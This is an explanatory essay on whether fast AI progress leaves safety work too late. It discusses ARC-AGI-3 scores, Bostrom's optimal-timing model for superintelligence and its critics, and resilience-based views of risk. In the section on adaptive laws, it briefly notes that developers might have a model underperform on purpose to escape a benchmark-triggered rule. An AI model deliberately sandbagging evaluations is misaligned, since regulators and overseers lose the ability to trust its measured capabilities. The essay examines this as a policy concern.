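# Does fast AI progress make later safety work too late? Timelines, recoverability and the cost of waiting

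## When safety work counts as too late

AI safety work is the research, testing, rule-making and practical defence meant to prevent or limit serious harm from artificial intelligence. It takes time, and it comes too late if the harm happens first. AI has advanced faster than most people expected, which has sharpened an old disagreement about when to do this work. Some think developers and governments can leave much of it until AI systems are more powerful and better understood, while others think it must be finished before those systems exist.

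An AI system's capabilities are what it is able to do, safely or not. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test launched in March 2026, is one measure of how quickly capabilities have grown. Its tasks are small turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that it tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The best AI model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

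That figure depends on how efficiently the model played as well as how many levels it finished, so it does not mean the model solved one puzzle in two hundred. For each level a model completes, the Foundation divides the number of moves a capable human tester needed by the number the model took, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 moves and the model 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. An unfinished level counts as zero. The score can therefore rise because the model wastes fewer moves or because it solves more games.

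By July the scores had begun to climb. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep between moves. It reached 99.9% on an adapted setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 81.2%.

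The standard figures are the fair comparison with the March results, because in March too a model had only its own previous reply to work from. Even on those figures, the leading models rose from under 1% to over 70% in eight months. The designers had not foreseen this. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they could solve, but GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The Foundation does not regard this as general human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and most of the world does not. A puzzle score also can't show when any dangerous capability will arrive. That requires a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. A useful timeline gives a range of probabilities instead of a single year.

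### Deferral and delay

Arguments about timing often confuse deferral, which means doing safety work later instead of now, with delay, which means developing or releasing AI later than would otherwise happen.

Deferring safety work and delaying AI development are separate choices. A company that trains its next model on schedule and studies its faults only once customers report them is deferring safety work but not delaying development. If it instead holds back a finished model for six months while its staff examine it, it is accepting a delay so that the safety work happens first. A person can also reject both, and want a great deal of safety research now while AI development continues at full speed. Someone else can consistently favour both, wanting governments to halt work on the largest models while thinking that research on today's models would teach little about their successors.

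Some simple arithmetic connects the two. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in T years if nobody holds it back, and the safety work it calls for takes W years. If researchers put off starting by d years, and developers hold the capability back by D years, the work is ready in time only if

d + W ≤ T + D.

With T = 6 and W = 4, researchers can wait two years and still finish on time. If they wait three, they finish a year late, unless developers also delay by a year.

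In practice nobody knows T. If a forecaster puts the chance that the capability arrives within six years at 40%, then a four-year programme that starts two years from now has a 40% chance of finishing too late. If the programme starts today, it finishes too late only if the capability arrives within four years. W is also uncertain and may change. Many people who favour deferral expect the same work to go faster later, with better tools and more realistic systems to study, while others doubt that certain steps can be sped up. Work that misses the deadline may still have some value, so "too late" can mean either that it no longer helps at all or that it helps less than it would have.

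### Different work, different deadlines

The inequality simplifies by treating safety work as one job with one deadline. Technical research includes alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, as well as methods for inspecting a model's inner workings or containing a model that misbehaves. If a result changes how developers train a model, they need it before training starts. A method for monitoring the model can come later, but they need it before the model begins to act with little supervision, which may happen inside the company well before any public release.

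Testers cannot finish testing a model before it exists, so most testing has to happen between training and use, and the developer decides how long that period is. Testers can prepare the tests in advance, but tests become obsolete. The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to build ARC-AGI-3, produced 135 games and tried them on about 500 people. Some six months after the launch, a model had nearly reached the maximum score on the adapted setup, and the Foundation now hopes to launch a successor in early 2027, as Faisal reports. If tests for dangerous behaviour become obsolete at anything like that rate, testers will have to start on the replacements almost as soon as they finish the originals.

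Law is slower because legislators have to agree on a text, regulators have to write guidance, and a new duty usually binds companies only from the day it takes effect. A statute can therefore pass years before a harm occurs and still take effect too late. To shorten the lag, *Adaptive AI Laws*, by the Penn State law professor Martin Skladany, proposes that lawmakers pass strict duties now that apply automatically once AI reaches a set benchmark or has a set effect, such as mounting job losses. In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that anyone can yet measure AI well enough for this. A vague trigger leaves companies unsure when the duties apply, while a precise one gives developers a reason to train towards the test, or to have a model underperform on purpose to escape the rule. Scores can also depend on the test setup. A law with its trigger at 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would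 have covered GPT-6.2 Astra on the adapted setup but not on the standard one.

Defences in society, such as repairing insecure software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, make an attack or accident less harmful regardless of who built the AI behind it. The deadline for this work depends more on when people who would misuse a capability get hold of it than on when a leading company first builds it, and that may be much later. The work also keeps some of its value after release. But thousands of separate hospitals, utilities and suppliers have to act, and no single developer can do it for them.

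The same forecast can thus leave enough time for one kind of work but too little for another. If a powerful model is a year away, that is probably enough time to write and run a set of tests, but probably not enough for a new statute to pass and take effect.

### Irreversible steps, recoverable harms

How much a delay in safety work matters depends on what people can still do afterwards. Some steps are irreversible, meaning that nobody can take them back. For example, a developer can't take back a model's published weights (the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model), because copies spread beyond its reach.

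A harm is recoverable if people can return to a good course after it, even when they cannot undo the step that caused it. Someone who drops a phone into a lake has lost the phone, but if they backed up their photographs and contacts, they can carry on with a new one. Irreversible steps often lead to recoverable harms, so showing that a step is irreversible is not enough to show that it is a disaster. People can recover only if they notice the harm while they still have the means to act.

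The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a permanent catastrophe. A canoeist drifting towards a waterfall passes that point where the current becomes too strong to paddle against, perhaps a hundred metres above the drop, where the water may still look calm. Work intended to prevent a permanent catastrophe from AI is too late after the point of no return, and people could pass that point without knowing.

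### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a dilemma about when to act on a new technology. Early on, people can change the technology easily because little depends on it, but they do not know what harms it will cause. By the time they know the harms, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The legal scholar Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise their systems rapidly, the systems are opaque, and the same system can spread through many sectors. Shen argues that competition between governments for advantage in AI also makes it worse, because they make rules in the name of national security that have little to do with measured risk, and learn less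 from one another's experience as a result.

The European Union's AI Act illustrates a drawback of acting early. According to Leicht, legislators first wrote rules mainly for AI systems in particular uses. When the field shifted to general-purpose models, they added late provisions for those, with thresholds for training computation. Then developers began to get much of their improvement by letting models compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold measures poorly, and a Code of Practice had to make further adjustments. In autumn 2025, before the Act was fully in force, the European Commission announced plans to revise it. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, note that American pressure to loosen the rules apparently contributed to that decision. The planned revision alone is therefore weaker evidence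 that the legislators had guessed wrong than the repeated rewriting before it. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also recall that when the first steam trains ran, authorities feared passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels.

Social media is a better example than AI of the consequences of acting late, because its harms have had time to show. Research now links it to educational harm among young people, which Skladany observes was uncertain when the technology emerged. Australia passed its Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act in 2024, and since December 2025 the large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. By then some of those platforms were about twenty years old, and the companies had to find and close accounts that teenagers were already using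 every day. A minimum age would have been far easier to impose in 2006, but hardly anyone could have shown then that it was needed.

Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma is to keep decisions correctable, since he did not expect better forecasting to remove it. When people cannot foresee a technology's effects, they should prefer options whose errors will show up soon and be easy to correct, keep alternatives open, and go on looking for errors after they have decided. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser take a similar view of AI law. They call the choice between bad early rules and dangerous inaction a fallacy, because it assumes that lawmakers get only one attempt, and they want regulators to gather evidence and revise rules throughout a law's life. They concede that this is hard, because institutions that have struggled to agree on a rule tend to leave it alone.

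By Collingridge's standard, a company unsure whether to release a model's weights should withhold them, since it can still publish them next year but cannot withdraw them once it has. But waiting is not fully correctable either, because a patient who dies before a treatment arrives cannot benefit from it. The remedy also helps least where a first error would leave nobody able to correct it.

### The main positions

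The positions on timing overlap, and some people hold more than one. Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible, or at least faster than now, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing it causes deaths that AI would have prevented. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects engineers to make AI safe much as they made aircraft safe, by correcting faults in each new design. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued for deferring safety work by comparing work against hostile AI to work against overpopulation on Mars. The precautionary view is that a possibly catastrophic technology should wait for good evidence of its safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take a strict form of this view. They hold that people must know how to align superintelligence,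 AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, before anyone builds it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wants developers to slow capabilities so that safety work can catch up, and in 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models.

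## The cost of waiting: lives lost while AI is held back

About 62 million people die each year, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, then many people it could have saved would die while it is held back until it is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how large a risk of catastrophe might be justified to save them. The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom had spent more than twenty years warning that AI could cause human extinction.

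Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison opponents of rapid development often use. A person who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home unharmed, but people who refuse superintelligence still die, mostly within a few decades. Bostrom sees humanity as more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient may live for some months, with a small risk of dying each day that adds up. The operation brings a much higher risk of dying that day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient could also wait for a better surgeon, just as humanity could delay superintelligence to do more safety work, but some people would die during the wait.

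### Only people now alive count

Bostrom judges each option by its effect on people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint. An impersonal standpoint also counts everyone who might live later. The difference matters most for extinction. A woman alive today would lose no more years of life in a catastrophe that kills everybody than if she died of a heart attack on the same day. From an impersonal standpoint, the catastrophe is far worse than all those individual deaths together, because it also prevents every later generation from existing.

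Bostrom adopts the person-affecting standpoint to see what follows from it, and does not claim that it settles the matter. He also leaves aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. In a note at the top of the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted on the forum LessWrong, he adds that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors.

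### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the argument has only two choices, launching superintelligence today or never building it. Bostrom estimates that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. He gets this by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from world life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result.

He bases life expectancy after a successful launch on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate permanently, so that people still died from accidents and violence but not from ageing, the average person would live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

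Now let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better whenever

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

At a 97% risk, a person would give up 40 fairly secure years for a 3% chance of 1,400, an average of 42 years. Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative because superintelligence might also reduce accidents and infections. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

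The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, Bostrom's limit would fall to 33%. That is still far more risk than engineers accept in a bridge, but the decision would be close for many people who put the danger from AI at about one in three.

### The best time to launch

In practice developers can also launch later, after more safety work. In his second model, Bostrom works out how long they should wait. He sets the yearly death rate at m0 = 1/40 (2.5%) before launch and m1 = 1/1,400 (about 0.07%) after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p0 and falls as safety work advances, so that after t years it is p0·e^(−st), where s is the speed of safety progress. When s is 0.1, each year removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk.

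Suppose the risk has now fallen to p, and developers are deciding whether to wait a little longer. During one more year a fraction m0 of people die. A launch today would have given a share 1 − p of them a long life, so the wait costs m0(1 − p) long lives per person. In return the risk falls by about sp, which saves that many long lives. Everyone who survives also gets an ordinary year of life in the meantime, and one year out of 1,400 is worth m1 of a long life. Waiting stops being worthwhile when cost and benefit are equal:

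m0(1 − p) = sp + m1, which gives p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s).

In his first appendix Bostrom reaches the same condition by calculus. He writes expected remaining life as a function of the launch date, sets its slope to zero, and gets a best waiting time of

t = (1/s) × ln[p0(m0 + s)/(m0 − m1)].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best time is now. When safety work makes no progress, s is zero and the condition reduces to 1 − m1/m0, which is the 97% limit again.

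If the starting risk is 50% and s = 0.1, developers should launch when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%, which takes roughly 9.5 years. (Bostrom's own tables give 9.4, because he defines 10% progress as the risk falling by exactly a tenth each year, which makes s slightly more than 0.1.) By then, on these figures, about a fifth of the people now alive will have died. But someone alive today has a 64% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 50% if developers launch at once.

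With s = 1, the target is a risk of about 2.4%, which developers reach in three years. With s = 0.01, the target is 69%, and the risk is already below that, so under the model there is no reason to wait.

Both slow and fast safety progress favour an early launch. At s = 0.01, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die, half of whom a launch would have saved. Waiting therefore loses more lives than the extra safety work saves. At s = 1, the risk drops from 50% to 18% in one year and 7% in two, so after three years there is hardly any left to remove. The best wait is longest at intermediate values of s, but with these death rates and a starting risk of 50%, it never exceeds ten years.

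The waits are short partly because Bostrom gives everyone the same death rate of 2.5% a year, chosen to produce an average of 40 more years of life. But only about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year. Real death rates are low for most people and climb steeply with age, so fewer people would die in the first decade of a delay than in the model. Putting 0.75% into the same formula, with s = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, lengthens the best wait from 9.5 years to about 21. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they grow older, so the best wait on Bostrom's other assumptions lies between those two figures.

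### Impatience and caution

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the year 3000 as much as a year of life now. Most people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3% a year, a year of life 50 years from now counts for about a fifth of a year today. The 1,400-year life then equals 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40-year life equals 18. This makes the longer life worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, down from 35 times as much. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

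In the timing model, discounting the future lengthens the wait, because the discount rate appears with m0 and s in the denominator and so lowers the risk at which developers should launch. Discounting can instead shorten the wait if life after the launch is much better than life now, because impatient people also dislike waiting for the better life.

Bostrom then accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He therefore values each additional year of life somewhat less than the one before, using a curve that health economists have fitted to people's choices. The table shows the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%. Each column adds one assumption to those in the column to its left.

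| Yearly fall in risk | Life-years only | 3% discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Caution about gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
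| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The extra assumptions hardly change the best launch date if safety work removes half the risk or more each year, but if it removes 1% or less, they can shift that date from today to beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive. Bostrom says long waits make sense only under special conditions. But at a starting risk of 50%, someone who discounts the future at 3% and expects slow safety progress would meet those conditions, unless they also expect life after the launch to be much better.

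The best launch date also differs from person to person. A woman of 85 with heart failure has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy man of 20 can wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should prefer an earlier date, since old, sick and poor people tend to have fewer years left.

Bostrom considers the opposing view that a life is more or less complete at 70 and further years add little. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a rushed launch, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but we can infer little from it about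 how much anyone would value living past 1,200.

### Fast first, slow at the end

Bostrom's advice, as far as he gives any, is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing before releasing it widely. He is therefore not a plain accelerationist. He expects safety research to go faster once the finished system exists, so a month of delay then would improve safety more than a month now. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. If the starting risk is 80% and safety work could remove a tenth of it each year, even his simplest model gives an optimal wait of almost fourteen years.

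An earlier paper by Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), weighs the costs and benefits of speeding up superintelligence against those of slowing it down, and argues that its designers must give it motives friendly to people before they build it.

Bostrom is much more sympathetic to a well-timed pause than to campaigns for one. He worries that a pause that comes too early may look pointless, and that people may then refuse another when they need it. If a ban exempts national security, the work may move into military programmes with less outside scrutiny. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban, AI could leap forward when it ends, leaving society with no experience of the intermediate systems. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom thinks a leading company that voluntarily uses up its lead on extra precautions would avoid most of these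 problems, although he notes that the leaders are only a few months ahead. He says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Would a pause end the boom?

Bostrom mentions a permanent ban as one danger among many, while others treat it as the main reason not to pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy argued that even a temporary pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period in which the field loses funding and interest, as it did in the 1970s and again around 1990.

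According to wolajacy, AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, which grows as chips steadily improve (Moore's law) and as investors pay for more of them. Recent progress looks exponential largely because investment has grown so fast, and that investment depends on market mood and the cost of borrowing. If a pause frightened investors away, progress would slow to the pace of Moore's law, and the boom would be hard to restart. On this view, people will never have a better opportunity to build superintelligence than now, and never building it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

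Even a pause that turned into an AI winter could be better than launching at once. Suppose that in the timing model developers face a 50% risk, s is 0.1, and they plan to pause for the ideal nine or ten years, but the pause becomes a winter and drags on. The delay would have to last more than 27 years before people now alive would have done better with an immediate launch, and longer still with more realistic death rates in the early years. This assumes that safety research continues at the same pace during the winter, but a collapse in AI funding could easily shrink safety budgets too. If s is 0.01, any delay leaves people now alive worse off.

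Three weeks earlier, the AI researcher Katja Grace had argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that a society that stopped AI would very probably start again, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the fear that AI would never return to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they never get warm again. Her argument is strong against that fear, but it does less to answer a 70-year-old who fears a twenty-year pause.

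How investors would react also depends on the kind of pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a single company stops training more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and product work, then resumes if its rivals do not follow. The company would still have products to sell and improve. Its share price might fall, since investors are paying partly for future models, but such a pause would be very different from shutting the industry down.

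### People who do not exist yet

The most obvious objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it leaves out future generations, even though he has argued for counting them. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he argued that delaying a technologically mature civilisation would be an enormous loss, because of all the people who could have lived in the meantime. But extinction would be a far greater loss, because it would waste all the billions of years that galaxies last, while a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of them. He concluded that someone who wants the greatest total happiness should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

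The two papers are consistent because they answer different questions. Someone alive today cannot wait ten million years, but humanity might be able to. Bostrom summarises a short model, published by D. Binder in 2021, in which the aim is for humanity to survive. Deaths from old age don't count in this model, since new people replace those who die. The reason not to wait is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. Waiting is better as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than these other dangers reduce the chance of surviving until the launch.

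If the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, then in the earlier example, with a starting risk of 50% and s = 0.1, developers should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1%. That takes 39 years, four times as long as in Bostrom's calculation. This result depends on the 0.1% figure, which nobody knows with confidence. If near-superintelligent systems made engineered pandemics much more likely, the other dangers would grow and the best wait would be shorter.

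Counting future beings does not always lead to caution. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay on the commentary site AI Frontiers, points out that people who want to maximise total wellbeing may also count the wellbeing of AI systems, if those systems can feel anything. If AI systems could be far happier and more numerous than humans, such people might accept a high risk of human extinction to fill the universe with happy machines. The essay is a polemic, and it concedes that many of the people it criticises would reject that conclusion. But it shows that an impersonal standpoint favours long delays only if losing humanity would also mean losing most of the future's value.

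### Killing most people so that a few live very long

A harsher objection applies even from the person-affecting standpoint. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. If a launch were certain to kill just under 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each, the average would be slightly more than 40 years per person. Under the now-or-never rule that launch should go ahead, though hardly anyone would describe it as surgery.

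A defender can reply that if nobody knows in advance who will survive, each person faces the same odds as in the original gamble, where everybody lives or everybody dies. Someone who would accept one gamble for their own sake has no selfish reason to refuse the other. But if the two gambles are equally good for each person, and the mass killing is plainly wrong, then perhaps the original gamble is wrong too.

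Adding caution about gambles does little to rule out very high risks. On the curve Bostrom uses, and with no discounting, a person would refuse the coin toss for a doubled life but would still accept a 93% chance of death for a chance at 1,400 years. Giving priority to the worst off can count for or against a launch. Bostrom applies it to people's prospects before the launch, which favours the old and the sick. If it were applied to outcomes instead, it would count heavily against a launch that left 97% of people dead.

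A better defence is that the 97% figure applies only if waiting achieves nothing. If safety work removes even a tenth of the risk each year, the model's limit falls to 19%, and developers who launched at 97% would be breaking Bostrom's own rule. This makes the conclusion less extreme, but the calculation still adds up years of life and leaves out the wrong of killing people who did not agree to the risk.

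### How long would people live?

Bostrom assumes the 1,400 years and offers no separate evidence that superintelligence could deliver them. He reasons that a system far better than any human scientist would speed up medicine enormously. That is plausible, but intelligence alone might not be enough to overcome ageing. For example, some experiments on ageing take years however clever the designer is. Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials before they can reach the whole world, though he says this about the AI systems that come just before superintelligence.

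If the gain were only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the best wait in the timing model would change considerably. With a starting risk of 50%, it would rise from 9.5 years to 20 if s = 0.1, and from zero to 74 years if s = 0.01. Almost everyone now alive would die before a 74-year wait ended. People who think superintelligence would bring good medicine but no cure for ageing therefore have a selfish reason to be patient.

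There may also be other ways to save the people now dying. Bostrom's model compares superintelligence with present medicine, but he agrees that progress elsewhere would make waiting less deadly. If people became confident that other research would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because the whole wait would carry about as much risk of death as ten years do now. More specialised AI might produce such treatments without the dangers of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a more speculative alternative in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book. They think people who hope to escape death would have better odds with brain preservation, for possible later revival, than with a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align. Nobody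 has ever revived a preserved human brain, so this mainly shows how poor they think the odds of a good launch are.

### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, although a launch would put everyone's life at stake. A heart patient who chooses surgery consents to the operation and risks only their own life. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, but he does not demand that everyone agree, which would amount to a ban. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reckoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

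Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject the question outright rather than accept 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom suggests that old people's worries about their grandchildren roughly cancel young people's worries about their grandparents. But he counts only relatives who are already alive, and Häggström cares about later generations too.

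Häggström is angriest about the paper's framing. He accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one standpoint. This seems partly unfair, since Bostrom states the limits of his standpoint at the start and again in his conclusions. Häggström also stresses that launching immediately is sometimes best in the model even at a 95% risk. In the basic model that happens only when safety work makes no progress, and at 10% progress a year the best wait is 15.5 years. His complaint is stronger as a worry about the paper's influence, because a company leader who already wants to go faster may remember the 97% figure without its conditions.

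Consent alone does not settle when to launch, because a majority could vote to launch and expose the minority to a risk they had refused, or vote to wait and leave some dying people without a treatment they wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a chance of a cure.

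## The view that errors can be corrected as they appear

Some writers think engineers, regulators and users discover most of a technology's faults by using it and repairing what goes wrong, so they doubt that a society learns much while it waits for proof of safety. In Bostrom's timing model, by contrast, the risk of a launch falls while developers hold the system back and study it. If the first view is right, some safety work on AI has to come late, because nobody yet knows which faults it should repair.

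### Anticipation and resilience

The best-known general case for this view is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He contrasts anticipation, in which people predict a danger and prevent it before anyone is hurt, with resilience, in which they let trials go ahead and rely on their ability to notice harm, recover from it and do better next time.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation and resilience need different resources. Anticipation requires people to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires general resources such as wealth, knowledge and good organisation, which people can use on problems they did not foresee. A city that knows how high its river rises can build a wall. It can't prepare a specific defence against a disease nobody has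 seen, but hospitals, laboratories and savings will help with whichever disease arrives.

According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist Short's (1990) review of the book, Wildavsky therefore prefers anticipation only where people can both predict a change and know what to do about it. If only one of these is true, Wildavsky still leans towards resilience.

Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He argued that the steam engine would never have passed such a test, since the first models of any machine are unreliable and later ones are safer because people have learned from the failures. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from,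 and more faults remain.

The rule can also make people less safe. In an example of Wildavsky's, described on the website Contemporary Thinkers, a regulator bans a mildly toxic chemical with a long record of use, and manufacturers may replace it with one that is less well understood. Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that the safety systems regulators had added to nuclear plants might interfere with one another. Precautions also cost money that could have protected people in other ways. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace. That estimate is doubtful because healthy people also find it easier to earn more, but the general point about cost still holds.

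Wildavsky infers that because society has become safer while new hazards kept arriving, the new things must have done more good than harm. Short thinks this goes too far. Scientists discovered many of those hazards by monitoring public health, often because governments took precautions of the kind Wildavsky distrusted. The American death rate roughly halved between the start of the twentieth century and 2003. Deaths from typhoid and diphtheria almost disappeared, partly because clean water and vaccination prevented people from falling ill. Short also objects that the people who gain from a trial are often not the ones its errors hurt.

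Wildavsky's position was more moderate than his slogans. In the 1979 letter he conceded that relying on resilience for everything would overload people's capacity to respond, and he wanted society to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He also said he would limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, because he wanted a variety of sources in case one failed. This protection depends on the sources failing independently. If thousands of hospitals and banks rely on the same AI model, a single flaw could affect all of them on the same day.

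### Soluble problems and fast progress

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch gives a more philosophical reason for confidence. He argues that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, so an evil persists only because nobody yet knows how to remove it. New problems will keep coming, because nobody can foresee what people will discover or what will follow from it. Precautions work only against dangers someone has already thought of, so Deutsch thinks a society that stops creating knowledge to stay safe will meet the next unforeseen danger with only the tools it already has.

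A soluble problem can still kill people before anyone solves it. An infected wound was a soluble problem in 1900, but doctors did not have penicillin until about forty years later. Deutsch does not deny this, since he offers his optimism as a claim about what is possible, not as a prophecy. His principle suggests that safety work needs a finite amount of time, but that could still be more than the time available.

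Marc Andreessen goes much further. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists Deutsch among its "patron saints", declares that more technology can solve any material problem, and treats the precautionary principle as an enemy. But a reader of Deutsch could just as well want researchers to learn how to align AI before anyone trains a bigger model. To argue from the value of knowledge to the value of speed, Andreessen must also assume that faster AI development produces safety knowledge more quickly than it produces danger.

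He offers some support for it in *Why AI Will Save the World*, also from 2023. He argues that AI will not decide to kill anyone because it is not alive and has no wishes, and that existing laws and AI-equipped defenders can deal with criminals who use it. The argument about misuse is serious, but the first argument is weak, because a system with no wishes of its own can still do great damage if its developers have trained it to pursue a goal and it pursues the wrong one.

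### AI as normal technology

The most careful modern version of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it with familiar methods and that it will change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

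"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. It argues that better models can arrive suddenly, but most benefits and harms come from use. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used it but workers used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

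Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason for caution. A tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting that a doctor suspected sepsis.

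On this view, people will have years to find faults in minor uses of AI before anyone relies on it in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and that the speed of adoption would be important to watch. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This weakens the claim that dangerous uses come last, though it does not refute the claim that AI will take decades to transform the whole economy.

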